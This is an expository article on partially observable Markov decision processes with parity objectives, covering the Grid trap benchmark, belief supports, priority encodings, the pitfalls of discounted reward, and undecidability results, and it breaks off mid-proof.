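# Reaching a goal again and again while avoiding unknown traps: partially observable environments with parity objectives

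## The problem: hidden position, hidden traps

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The model comes from operations research, and people in artificial intelligence and robotics use it for tasks like navigation, where a robot's sensors rarely capture its whole situation. Most of this work scores the agent by the reward it collects. A smaller body of work considers runs that never end and requires the agent to visit a goal infinitely often while entering traps only finitely often. The main questions are whether any rule of behavior meets this condition in a given environment, and whether a computer can find that rule.

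A small example of such an environment is Grid, a test problem from *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014). The agent moves on a 4×4 board with the goal in the lower right cell and traps in some of the others. The first move, whatever it is, puts the agent in the upper left corner of one of two trap layouts, each with probability 0.5, and the traps stay fixed after that. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and every move succeeds except a move into the outer wall, which does nothing. When the agent reaches the goal, it restarts in the upper left corner of the same layout.

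The agent observes only whether its current cell is the start, a trap, the goal, or none of these. It can't spot a trap from the next cell over, so it finds one only by stepping on it.

(In their short summary of Grid, Chatterjee and colleagues place both goal and bad cells at random. Their detailed description of the 4×4 board fixes the goal and varies only the traps. They also count six signals in one place and four in the other. None of this changes the problem much.)

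The 4×4 version has 33 states because it has one start state and a copy of the 16-cell board for each of two layouts. The larger boards, up to 8×8 with 129 states, follow the same formula, 2n² + 1, so they also have only two layouts each.

The agent may enter traps finitely often, and in Grid it may need to. It can walk to a cell that is a trap in one layout and harmless in the other, and learn from the signal which layout it is in. Since it already knows both layouts, it then knows where all the traps are. If each layout has a trap-free route from the corner to the goal, the agent can follow the route for its layout forever, having entered a handful of traps at most. An agent that must *never* enter a trap can't test a cell this way, so if the two layouts have no safe route in common, it has no certain way to reach the goal even once.

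### The grid as a POMDP

A POMDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a finite set of signals, a rule that determines which signal the agent receives in each state, and an initial state. For the 4×4 grid, these are the 33 states, the four moves, a table in which every transition after the first move is certain, the four signals, the rule that assigns them to states, and the start. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which each state has its own signal, so the agent always knows which state it is in.

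In the definition that Chatterjee and colleagues use, each state gives one fixed signal. That sounds too restrictive, because real sensors are noisy, but it costs nothing. One can fold the latest sensor reading $z$ into the state, so that the new state is a pair $(s,z)$, and move the noise into the transition probabilities:

$$T'((s,z),a)(s',z') = T(s,a)(s')\cdot O(s',a)(z').$$

Here $T$ gives the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, and $O$ gives the chance of reading $z'$ on arrival.

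A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the past actions and signals, possibly with some randomness. It must treat two histories the same if they look the same to the agent. Memory is valuable because a policy without it must choose its action the same way in every ordinary cell of the grid. An agent that always goes down gets stuck at the bottom of the left column (unless a trap along the way changes the signal). An agent that tosses a coin between down and right keeps reaching the goal, but every cell lies on some down-and-right route, so with probability 1 it also steps on every trap infinitely often.

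A little memory can be enough to reach a goal from a hidden position. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, describes an earlier 4×4 grid that has no traps and where all cells except the goal look alike. The best policy needs two memory states, one for "go down" and one for "go right". The agent alternates between them until the goal appears, without ever working out which cell it is in.

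In Grid, the agent needs to find out the layout. The POMDP treats uncertainty about the layout the same way as uncertainty about position, by making the hidden state the pair (cell, layout). This is why the board appears twice among the 33 states. The same construction works for any finite list of maps, as Quilter, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments*. If the agent can also see its position after every move, it is uncertain only about the map. More generally, according to Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, facing one of several environments without knowing which is equivalent to facing a single environment without knowing the initial state.

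Including the trap layout in the state increases the number of states. Two possible layouts require two copies of the board. If each of the fourteen cells other than the corner and the goal could independently hold a trap, the 4×4 grid would need 2¹⁴ copies and would have 262,145 states. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) tests its planner on a 13×13 map in which many cells may or may not hold an obstacle. The state there consists of the robot's position and the contents of the unknown cells, which gives 169 × 2¹²⁴ possibilities, or roughly 3.6 × 10³⁹.

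In Grid, the agent can keep track of its position by counting its moves, because it starts in a known corner, its moves never fail, and it sees when it has reached the goal. It doesn't know the layout. In the cheese maze, another benchmark of Chatterjee and colleagues, the poison cells never change, but the agent's position is uncertain. The agent sees only the walls next to it, three of the maze's cells look identical, and each visit to the goal drops the agent somewhere at random. The more cells it can restart in, the less it knows about where it is. Position is even harder to determine in their Hallway problem, where an office has 15 locations and the agent can face four ways in each. Its sensors report walls relative to the way it is facing, and one action in five has no effect. An environment that combined Hallway's sensors with Grid's traps would hide both the agent's position and the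 location of the traps.

### Belief and belief support

The agent can't see the state, but it can work out how likely each state is. This probability distribution is its belief. After the first move in Grid, the belief is 1/2 on the corner of one layout and 1/2 on the corner of the other. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe the belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent with the correct belief would learn nothing more about the current state from its past actions and signals.

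Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$, the action $a$ and the signal $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a)(o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a)(s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the move, based on the old belief. The factor in front weights that probability by how likely the state is to produce the signal, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

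Suppose an agent has narrowed its position to two cells, each with probability 1/2. It stands still and reads a wall sensor that fires with probability 0.9 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second. The sensor fires. The first cell gets weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of the first cell is now 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A second firing would raise this probability to 0.95, while no firing on the second reading would lower it to 0.36.

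The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. In this example, it contains both cells before and after the reading. The sensor can fire in either cell, so repeated firings never change the support, even though they bring the belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

Two versions of a four-cell corridor show when the support changes. The third cell is the goal, the other three look alike, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. In Cassandra and colleagues' version, moves always succeed. If the agent goes right and doesn't see the goal, it must be in the second or last cell. If it goes right again and still doesn't see the goal, it must be in the last cell. In the 1998 version, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. After the same two moves without seeing the goal, the agent assigns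 probabilities of 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736 to the first, second and last cells. It can't rule out any of the three until it sees the goal.

In Grid, as in the first corridor, the support alone determines the belief, so dropping the probabilities loses no information. Every signal either fits both layouts equally well or rules one of them out completely. The support therefore contains either two states, each with probability one half, or a single state.

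In other environments, supports lose some information, but people still work with them for two reasons. First, a POMDP with finitely many states has finitely many supports but a continuum of possible beliefs. Second, an agent whose policy has finite memory forms a Markov chain with its environment, a random process that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. Whether that chain meets the goal-and-trap condition with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. Chatterjee and colleagues count this as an advantage of asking for probability 1, because the answer doesn't depend on getting the numbers exactly right. For example, it is the same whether a sensor fires 80% or 90% of the time. The exact probabilities can matter if the policy has unlimited memory, since it can then act on evidence that accumulates without ever becoming conclusive.

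### Two senses of "learning"

Chatterjee and colleagues describe the agent's aim in Grid as learning the maze. "Learning" can refer to two different situations, and a theorem about one usually does not apply to the other.

In Grid, the agent has a correct model. Before the agent takes a step, the solver has a file that contains both layouts, every transition and the probability 0.5. The agent only has to infer one bit during the run, which is which layout is real. Work on planning generally assumes a correct model, and *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) states outright that the controller knows all the parameters that define the POMDP. This is a strong assumption. If the wall sensor above really fired half the time in both cells, an agent with the wrong figures would still compute its 0.82, even though the sensor's readings would carry no information about which cell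 it was in.

"Learning" can also mean that nobody supplies the model. The agent, or whoever trains it, doesn't know the transition probabilities or what the signals mean, and has to find a policy from trial runs. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) makes the same distinction using the standard terms, "planning" when the full model is available and "reinforcement learning" when it isn't.

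Two works from 2026 each handle either hidden states or an unknown model, but not both. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) presents a sound method for computing policies in POMDPs for any condition in linear temporal logic (LTL, a formal language for statements such as "always eventually the goal"). The method needs the model, and a version without one is future work. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that learns policies for LTL conditions from experience, with guarantees, but in MDPs, where the agent sees the state. Simply combining the two methods is not enough to handle hidden states and an unknown model together.

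If we assign prior probabilities to the possible models, the unknown model becomes part of the hidden state, and learning it means updating a belief. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes these "Bayes-adaptive" models as a link between planning and reinforcement learning. Grid is a tiny example, with two possible worlds and a prior of 1/2 on each. The usual Bayes-adaptive POMDP is much bigger, because its hidden state includes a running count of the transitions and signals so far. Over an endless run those counts grow without limit, so the model has infinitely many states and theorems about finite POMDPs don't directly apply.

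The agent does not need a prior over the possible maps if there are finitely many and it must succeed with probability 1. A policy succeeds with probability 1 on average over the maps exactly when it does so on each map, whatever positive weights the average uses. For expected reward the weights do matter, and Brice and colleagues have the agent keep a separate belief for each environment, ruling out an environment when a signal contradicts it. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where the agent knows only a set of possible models and its policy must work even in the worst of them.

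### Undecidable and EXPTIME-complete

Two terms from complexity theory describe how hard it is to compute a policy. Both apply to the problem of deciding whether a suitable policy exists, given a complete description of a POMDP and its objective.

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, no matter how much time and memory the algorithm uses. An algorithm may still answer it correctly on many inputs.

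A problem is EXPTIME-complete if an algorithm can solve it in time exponential in the size of the input and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be efficiently rewritten as a case of it. Any algorithm for such a problem takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

Whether some policy meets its objective with probability 1 is undecidable for POMDPs in general. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning about uncertain events. The question remains undecidable even when the sole requirement is that the agent enter traps only finitely often. Restricting it to policies with finite memory makes it EXPTIME-complete. Checking a given policy is far easier. For the simpler requirement that the agent always avoid bad states, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, point out that checking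 a given finite controller takes polynomial time.

Grid is still not hard to solve. A POMDP with 33 states can have up to 2³³ − 1 belief supports, about 8.6 billion, but in the 4×4 grid the agent can encounter at most 49: the start, the 32 single states, and the 16 pairs that match a cell in one layout with the same cell in the other. Chatterjee and colleagues' solver handles even the 8×8 grid in under six seconds.

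## Writing the requirement as a parity objective

A run is an infinite sequence of states, actions and signals, and an objective is the set of runs that count as successes. The goal-and-trap objective depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often. Every run has at least one such state, because the run is infinite and the number of states is finite.

The goal half of the requirement is a Büchi objective: the run must visit the goal infinitely often. In linear temporal logic this is GF goal, where G means "at every time from now on" and F means "now or at some later time". However far the run has gone, another visit to the goal is still to come. The trap half is a coBüchi objective, FG ¬trap, which means that from some time on the run contains no traps. The whole requirement is

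$$\mathrm{GF}\,\text{goal}\;\wedge\;\mathrm{FG}\,\neg\text{trap}.$$

A parity objective expresses both halves of the requirement by giving each state a whole-number priority. A run succeeds if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is even. Traps have priority 3, the goal has priority 2 and every other cell has priority 1.

The requirement largely determines these numbers. A run that never leaves ordinary cells fails, so ordinary cells need an odd priority. A run that keeps visiting both ordinary cells and the goal succeeds, so the goal needs a higher, even priority. If the run also keeps visiting traps, it fails, so traps need an odd priority above the goal's. The smallest numbers that fit are 1, 2 and 3, which are already enough to make the general problem undecidable.

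Here are three runs on the 4×4 Grid, where the shortest lap from corner to goal passes through seven cells:

| Run | Priorities along the run | Highest priority seen infinitely often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traps on the first lap, then a trap-free lap forever | 1 1 3 1 3 1 2, then 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 repeating | 2 | succeeds |
| One trap on every lap | 1 1 1 3 1 1 2 repeating | 3 | fails |
| One clean lap, then pushing against the corner wall forever | 1 1 1 1 1 1 2, then 1 repeating | 1 | fails |

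The objective depends only on whether the trap visits ever stop, so a run that enters a trap on laps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on also fails, even though the share of its time spent in traps shrinks toward zero.

### Highest or lowest

Many papers use the lowest priority instead of the highest. Chatterjee and colleagues do so in their robotics benchmarks, where a trap has priority 1, the goal 2 and every other cell 3, and a run succeeds if the lowest priority it visits infinitely often is even. Replacing each priority $p$ with $4-p$ converts one version to the other. This reverses the order and keeps even numbers even, so the same runs succeed. For larger sets of priorities, the 4 can be replaced by any even number at least as large as the highest priority.

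One can also check the agreement against the *Hanoi Omega-Automata (HOA) format*, a file format for exchanging automata between tools, which spells out each parity condition as a formula. Write Inf(k) for "priority k occurs infinitely often" and Fin(k) for "only finitely often". With priorities 0 to 3, the "highest is even" condition is

$$\mathrm{Fin}(3)\wedge(\mathrm{Inf}(2)\vee(\mathrm{Fin}(1)\wedge\mathrm{Inf}(0))).$$

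No cell has priority 0, so Inf(0) is false and the formula shrinks to Fin(3) ∧ Inf(2), which means traps finitely often and the goal infinitely often. The "lowest is even" condition is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(0)\vee(\mathrm{Fin}(1)\wedge(\mathrm{Inf}(2)\vee\mathrm{Fin}(3))).$$

Inf(0) drops out again. A run that visits both traps and ordinary cells only finitely often must keep visiting the goal, so Fin(3) adds nothing here and the formula reduces to Fin(1) ∧ Inf(2), which is the same requirement in this numbering.

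The two conventions are easy to mix up when a theorem mentions only the set of priorities. Priorities 1 and 2 give a Büchi objective in the work of Belly and colleagues, who use the highest priority, and a coBüchi objective in *Randomness for Free* (2010), which uses the lowest. These two objectives differ greatly in difficulty.

### A numbering that is too weak

It's tempting to number the cells by how good they are, with 2 for the goal, 1 for a trap and 0 for everything else. Under the "highest" rule, a run then succeeds if it visits the goal infinitely often, whatever else it does. It also succeeds if it visits neither the goal nor any trap infinitely often, since only 0 is left. In logic, this is

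$$\mathrm{GF}\,\text{goal}\;\vee\;\mathrm{FG}\,\neg\text{trap},$$

so the "and" has turned into an "or". The second run in the table hits a trap on every lap forever and now counts as a success. So does the third, in which the agent gives up and stands in the corner.

Belly and colleagues describe omega-regular objectives in terms of bad events that later good events must trump. This shows why it is a mistake to give traps a lower priority than the goal. If the goal has priority 2 and traps have priority 1, each visit to the goal trumps the traps before it. If traps have priority 3, no state has a higher priority, so the agent eventually has to stop entering them.

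Both versions have names in automata theory. *Why These Automata Types?* (Boker, 2018) defines Rabin and Streett conditions using pairs of a "bad" set and a "good" set. A run meets a Rabin condition if, for at least one pair, it visits the bad set finitely often *and* the good set infinitely often. It meets a Streett condition if, for every pair, it visits the bad set finitely often *or* the good set infinitely often. The goal-and-trap requirement is therefore a single Rabin pair, with the traps as the bad set and the goal as the good set, while the tempting numbering gives a single Streett pair on the same sets.

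### Tasks with more than one goal

In the office and maze benchmarks of Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent must visit two areas, A and D, infinitely often and two others, B and C, only finitely often. In general, no assignment of priorities to cells can express this requirement. A run that keeps visiting only one of A and D must fail, so its highest recurring priority must be odd. Take one such run for A and one for D. A third run that keeps visiting exactly the cells that recur in either of them should succeed, but its highest recurring priority is the larger of their two odd numbers, so it fails.

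The missing ingredient is memory of which area comes next. A deterministic parity automaton supplies it. This is a finite machine that reads the label of each state the run enters and moves to exactly one next state of its own. The priorities belong to the automaton's states. For this task, five states are enough: "A due", "D due", "round complete", and two trap states, one for when A is due and one for when D is due. The table gives the next automaton state and its priority:

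| Area due | Run enters an ordinary cell | enters A | enters D | enters B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A due (1) | D due (1) | A due (1) | trap, A due (3) |
| D | D due (1) | D due (1) | round complete (2) | trap, D due (3) |

The automaton starts with A due, and A is due again after each complete round. If the run enters B or C infinitely often, priority 3 recurs and the run fails. Otherwise, it succeeds exactly when it completes infinitely many rounds, or equivalently, when it visits both A and D infinitely often.

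To get back to an ordinary parity objective, run the automaton alongside the POMDP. A state of this product is a pair $(s,q)$ of a POMDP state and an automaton state. If $\tau$ is the automaton's transition function and $L(s')$ the label of $s'$, the product moves as follows:

$$T^{\times}((s,q),a)(s',q')=\begin{cases}T(s,a)(s') & \text{if } q'=\tau(q,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

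The pair has the same priority as $q$ and gives the same signal as $s$. The agent has the same actions and receives the same signals as in the original POMDP, so every policy for the product is also a policy for the original, with the same chance of success.

This makes the model larger. The smaller Hallway problem has 62 states and Chatterjee and colleagues also use a five-state automaton for this task, so the product could have 310 states. They list 180, presumably because many of the pairs can never occur. Their "coverage" task, to visit A, B and C at least once in any order, needs an automaton with eight states, one for each set of areas the agent might have visited so far.

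Sometimes the model's states already record the history that the objective depends on. In the space shuttle problem, the shuttle must deliver supplies to two stations infinitely often and bump into them only finitely often. The model's 11 states already distinguish the station the shuttle visited last from the other one, so a single priority for "delivery to the other station" expresses the delivery requirement without an automaton.

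This construction covers every task that one can write in linear temporal logic. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) gives the standard theorem that each formula has a deterministic parity automaton accepting exactly the sequences that satisfy it. The automaton can be enormous, though. The translation in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) produces up to $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states for a formula of length $n$, and in the worst case no translation does fundamentally better. The navigation tasks above are nowhere near the worst case. (The same automata can also generate rewards for training an agent.)

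### Reach-avoid and discounted reward

There are two better-known ways to specify roughly the same behavior. One is the reach-avoid objective, ¬trap U goal, where U means "until". The agent must reach the goal once and must not enter a trap before that.

A version of Grid with one trap per layout shows how much stricter the reach-avoid objective is than the goal-and-trap objective. The trap is just to the right of the starting corner in one layout and just below it in the other. The agent can leave the corner only by going right or down, and either move hits a trap with probability 1/2, so no policy meets the reach-avoid objective with probability above 1/2. The agent can easily meet the goal-and-trap objective, because its first move out of the corner reveals the layout and it never has to enter a trap more than once.

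Reach-avoid is also more lenient because nothing after the first visit to the goal matters. In Grid this makes no difference, because the agent restarts in the same layout and can repeat whatever worked. But if the goal were on the edge of a pit, the agent could reach it once and then fall in, satisfying reach-avoid but not the parity objective.

The other familiar choice is discounted reward. The agent earns something at the goal and pays something at a trap, and a payment $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ below 1. Suppose a maze has two loops through the goal. The short loop takes 5 steps and crosses a trap on the second step, while the long loop takes 10 steps and is free of traps. Let the goal be worth 100 and a trap cost 1, the figures Belly and colleagues use to train agents in a different environment, and let $\gamma$ be 0.95. Walking the short loop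 forever is worth

$$\frac{100\cdot 0.95^{5}-0.95^{2}}{1-0.95^{5}}\approx 338,$$

and walking the long loop forever is worth

$$\frac{100\cdot 0.95^{10}}{1-0.95^{10}}\approx 149.$$

The agent that maximizes reward takes the short loop and enters the trap on every lap, forever.

Raising the penalty above about 48 works in this maze, but a large penalty also discourages the agent from finding out where the traps are. In the one-trap version of Grid, with the same reward and discount, a penalty above about 513 makes it optimal to stay in the corner forever. On a 31×31 board with the same two possible trap positions, a penalty of about 10 is enough to keep the agent in the corner, because the goal is 60 moves away and its discounted value is much smaller. So no single penalty gives the right behavior in all three mazes.

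Long-run average reward fixes part of this, because a few early trap entries don't change the average and the agent is free to explore. But the penalty still has to exceed a threshold that depends on the map (50 for the two loops above), and the average is the same whether a run stops entering traps or keeps entering them on laps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Reward is still the right tool when each trap entry costs a known amount in repairs, because we can weigh that cost against speed. The parity objective is for cases where no amount of speed should justify continuing to enter traps forever.

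### What "finitely often" allows

Changing any finite stretch of a run does not change whether it meets the goal-and-trap objective. Early mistakes therefore do not make a run fail, but the objective also sets no limit on their number. A run with a million trap entries succeeds if the agent then stops entering traps and keeps returning to the goal. The objective also does not limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal or how long it goes between visits. If a finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1, the *expected* number of trap entries is finite, because the agent and environment together form a finite Markov chain that eventually leaves every trap state for good. A policy with unlimited memory can succeed with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected number of trap entries.

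An automaton can impose a hard limit on trap entries by counting them up to $k$ and moving to a permanent failure state on the next one. With $k=0$, entering any trap is a failure. In the one-trap version of Grid, $k=1$ is enough for the agent to succeed with probability 1.

For a visit to a trap to be forgiven, the agent must also be able to get out. Belly and colleagues use a version of the "tiger" problem, a standard example in which the agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The agent can listen for as long as it likes, but if it opens the wrong door, it enters a state called "dead" and stays there at every later step, so a single mistake makes the run fail. The run also fails if the agent can leave a trap but can no longer reach the goal. A policy with any chance of entering either kind of trap succeeds with probability below 1.

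### Objectives the agent can and cannot check

In Grid, traps and the goal each have their own signal, so the full record of signals determines whether the run succeeded. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, call such an objective visible, meaning that any two runs with the same actions and signals either both succeed or both fail. A parity objective is visible if the signal alone determines the priority.

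The record is infinite, so no finite part of it can confirm that the agent will succeed. An agent that has reached the goal a thousand times without hitting a trap can still fail.

Now suppose traps in the one-trap version of Grid give the same signal as ordinary cells. The objective is no longer visible, because an agent that goes right on every lap gets identical signals in both layouts but hits a trap on every lap in only one of them. The best probability of success falls from 1 to 1/2, because the agent has to leave the corner infinitely often to keep reaching the goal. It therefore goes right infinitely often or down infinitely often, and either choice fails in one of the two layouts.

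An agent can still sometimes achieve an invisible objective. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) gives an example with six states that all produce the same signal. The agent may visit two of them only finitely often. If it alternates its two actions, then with probability 1 it ends up in a loop that avoids both bad states, although it never finds out when this has happened.

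When there are several areas to visit, visibility also determines whether the agent can track the automaton's state. In the maze benchmarks of Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent can observe the marked areas, so it always knows this state. In Hallway, the sensors detect only walls, so the automaton's state can be as uncertain as the agent's position. The general problem is undecidable even for visible objectives.

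### How certain success has to be

In a random environment, a policy $\sigma$ achieves each objective $\varphi$ with some probability $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma}(\varphi)$. One can require different degrees of certainty.

Almost-sure satisfaction means that some policy $\sigma$ has $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma}(\varphi)=1$. This is slightly weaker than requiring success on every possible run. In Hallway, any action can fail, so there is a possible run in which every action fails and the agent never moves. That run has probability 0, so it does not prevent almost-sure satisfaction.

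Limit-sure satisfaction means that for every $\varepsilon>0$ some policy, which may depend on $\varepsilon$, has $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma}(\varphi)\geq 1-\varepsilon$. Threshold satisfaction means that some policy has $\mathbb{P}^{\sigma}(\varphi)\geq\lambda$ for a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the one-trap version of Grid, for example, the agent can meet the reach-avoid objective with threshold $\lambda$ exactly when $\lambda\leq 1/2$.

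Almost-sure satisfaction implies limit-sure satisfaction, but the reverse can fail when the state is hidden. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*. An agent gets no useful signals and has two actions, "wait" and "commit". It starts in a state where committing is fatal. Each time it waits, it has some chance, say 1/2, of moving to a second state, where committing takes it to the target. If it waits $n$ times and then commits, it succeeds with probability $1-2^{-n}$, which is more than 99.9% for ten waits. No policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, because whenever the agent commits, there is some chance that it is still in the first state, and if it waits forever, it never reaches the target.

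If the agent could see its state, it would wait until it had moved and then commit, succeeding with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues note that in fully visible MDPs, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide for such reachability objectives. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) proves the same for parity objectives in robust MDPs, where the agent sees the state but the transition probabilities are uncertain.

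## Proofs that no general algorithm exists

Whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable policy exists depends on the objective and on how certain success has to be. The table covers general POMDPs with no limit on the policy's memory.

| Objective | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never enter a trap | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reachability: reach the goal once | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
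| Büchi: visit the goal infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| coBüchi: enter traps only finitely often | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity, including goal-and-trap | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The oldest results concern probability thresholds. Paz proved in 1971 that no algorithm can decide whether an agent without any signals can reach a target with at least a given probability. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) extended such results to planning and showed that no algorithm can compute even a rough estimate of the best probability. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011), in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, extended the threshold results to safety, Büchi and coBüchi objectives for agents without signals. Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) proved that limit-sure reachability is undecidable.

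*On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, by Baier, Bertrand and Größer, gives an algorithm that decides whether a policy can achieve a reachability or Büchi objective almost surely, and proves that the same question is undecidable for coBüchi objectives. The undecidability proof covers policies that don't randomize, and Gimbert extended it to those that do. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger showed that deciding the question for reachability and Büchi objectives requires exponential time in the worst case. They credit the result for safety objectives to earlier work on two-player games with hidden information.

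Safety is the only objective in the table whose limit-sure problem is decidable. Belly and colleagues prove that if no policy avoids the traps with probability 1, then every policy has at least some fixed positive chance of entering one within an exponential number of steps. Policies therefore cannot avoid the traps with probability arbitrarily close to 1 either.

Asadi and colleagues still listed the reachability and parity entries this way in December 2025.

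### Why the traps cause the trouble

When success must be almost sure, only the coBüchi half of the goal-and-trap objective is undecidable on its own. The goal half is easier because a failed attempt to reach the goal does not violate the objective.

A belief support is *good* if some policy starting there visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1. The exact probabilities in the belief don't matter, because such a policy must succeed from every state in the support. An action is *acceptable* at a good support if every signal that could follow leads to another good support. An agent that always picks at random among the acceptable actions will succeed. Wherever it is, some sequence of acceptable actions could reach the goal, and the agent has a chance of choosing that sequence. There are finitely many combinations of state and support, so its chance of reaching the goal this way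 never falls below some positive minimum. The agent has infinitely many attempts, so it reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1.

An agent that acts this way may also step on traps infinitely often. To satisfy the coBüchi condition, it must make only finitely many mistakes, and whether it can do so may depend on the exact probabilities, which belief supports omit.

The difficulty of the two halves reverses when the agent needs only a positive chance of success. According to Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, the coBüchi question becomes EXPTIME-complete and the Büchi question undecidable. The coBüchi question gets easier because an agent with any chance of eventually avoiding traps must have some chance of reaching a state from which it can avoid them forever with probability 1. The algorithm therefore looks for such states and checks whether the agent can reach one.

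### A policy that waits longer every round

Belly and colleagues give a five-state example in which the agent can meet the goal-and-trap objective, but only with unlimited memory. It resembles the earlier example with the actions "wait" and "commit", except that a mistake isn't fatal and the agent has to commit again and again.

From the start state, the agent moves to either the "unready" or the "ready" state, each with probability 1/2. Both states give the same signal, which I'll call a blank.

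If the agent waits, it returns to the start with some probability, say 1/2, and the start has its own signal. Otherwise, a ready agent stays ready, and an unready agent becomes ready half the time. If the agent commits, it goes to the goal if ready and to a trap if not. The goal and the trap give the same signal, and both lead back to the start.

After one blank, the agent is unready with probability 1/2. Each further blank in a row halves this probability, so after $n$ blanks it is $1/2^n$. (Returns to the start don't affect the calculation, because they are equally likely from both states.)

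The policy divides the run into rounds. In round $n$, the agent waits until it has seen $n$ blanks in a row and then commits. If it goes back to the start before that, it begins counting again. Every round ends with probability 1, and round $n$ ends in a trap with probability $1/2^n$. The expected number of trap entries over the whole infinite run is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}=1.$$

The average number of times the agent enters a trap is finite, so with probability 1 it enters traps only finitely often. Every round without a trap ends at the goal, so the agent visits the goal infinitely often. It has about a 29% chance of never entering a trap, and the chance that it enters one after the tenth round is below 0.1%.

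The agent never finds out which rounds failed. Separate signals for the goal and the trap wouldn't help, because the result of one round doesn't affect the next.

Under this policy, the rounds get longer. If waiting sends the agent back to the start half the time, the tenth round takes 1,534 steps on average before the agent commits, and the twentieth takes about 1.6 million. This is partly because the agent waits for more blanks than necessary. If it instead waits for $2\log_2 n$ blanks in round $n$, rounded up, its chance of error is at most $1/n^2$. The expected number of trap entries is then still below 1.65, and the twentieth round takes only 766 steps on average. But $\log_2 n$ blanks are too few. The chance of error is then roughly $1/n$, these chances add up to infinity, and because the rounds are independent, the agent enters traps infinitely often with probability 1.

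No finite-memory controller can succeed here. Take a deterministic controller with $m$ memory states. It receives the same signal throughout a series of blanks, so after $m$ blanks its memory states start to repeat. If it hasn't committed by then, it won't commit until after the next return to the start. Every commitment therefore comes after at most $m$ blanks and has a chance of at least $1/2^m$ of entering the trap. The controller has to commit infinitely often to keep reaching the goal, so with probability 1 it also enters the trap infinitely often. With ten memory states, it enters the trap at least once per 1,024 commitments on average.

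A randomized controller can wait longer, but it also fails, because any series of blanks that leads it to commit could also occur while the agent is still unready. The controller and the environment together form a finite Markov chain, where a mistake that always remains possible happens infinitely often.

### Words that an automaton accepts almost certainly

In the example, the agent can make its chance of error as small as it likes by waiting. In general, though, no algorithm can determine whether a sequence of actions with this effect exists. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963.

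A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP without useful signals. It reads a word, which is a finite sequence of letters, and each letter moves it at random from one state to another, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It accepts the word if it ends in one of its accepting states. Write $A(w)$ for the probability that automaton $A$ accepts the word $w$. The value-1 problem asks whether

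$$\sup_{w}A(w)=1,$$

or in other words, whether the automaton accepts some words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It need not accept any single word with probability exactly 1.

Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, gives a short proof that this problem is undecidable. It starts from Post's correspondence problem, a matching puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Each letter of the puzzle stands for a pair of binary strings, for example:

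| Letter | Upper string | Lower string |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 101 |
| b | 10 | 00 |
| c | 011 | 11 |

The task is to find a word whose upper strings, joined together, match its lower strings. Here "acbc" works, since both rows give 101110011.

A small automaton can read a binary string and accept it with probability equal to the number that the string represents after a binary point. It accepts 101, for instance, with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Let $u(w)$ and $l(w)$ be these numbers for the upper and lower strings of $w$. By tossing a coin at the beginning, a larger automaton can accept $w$ with probability

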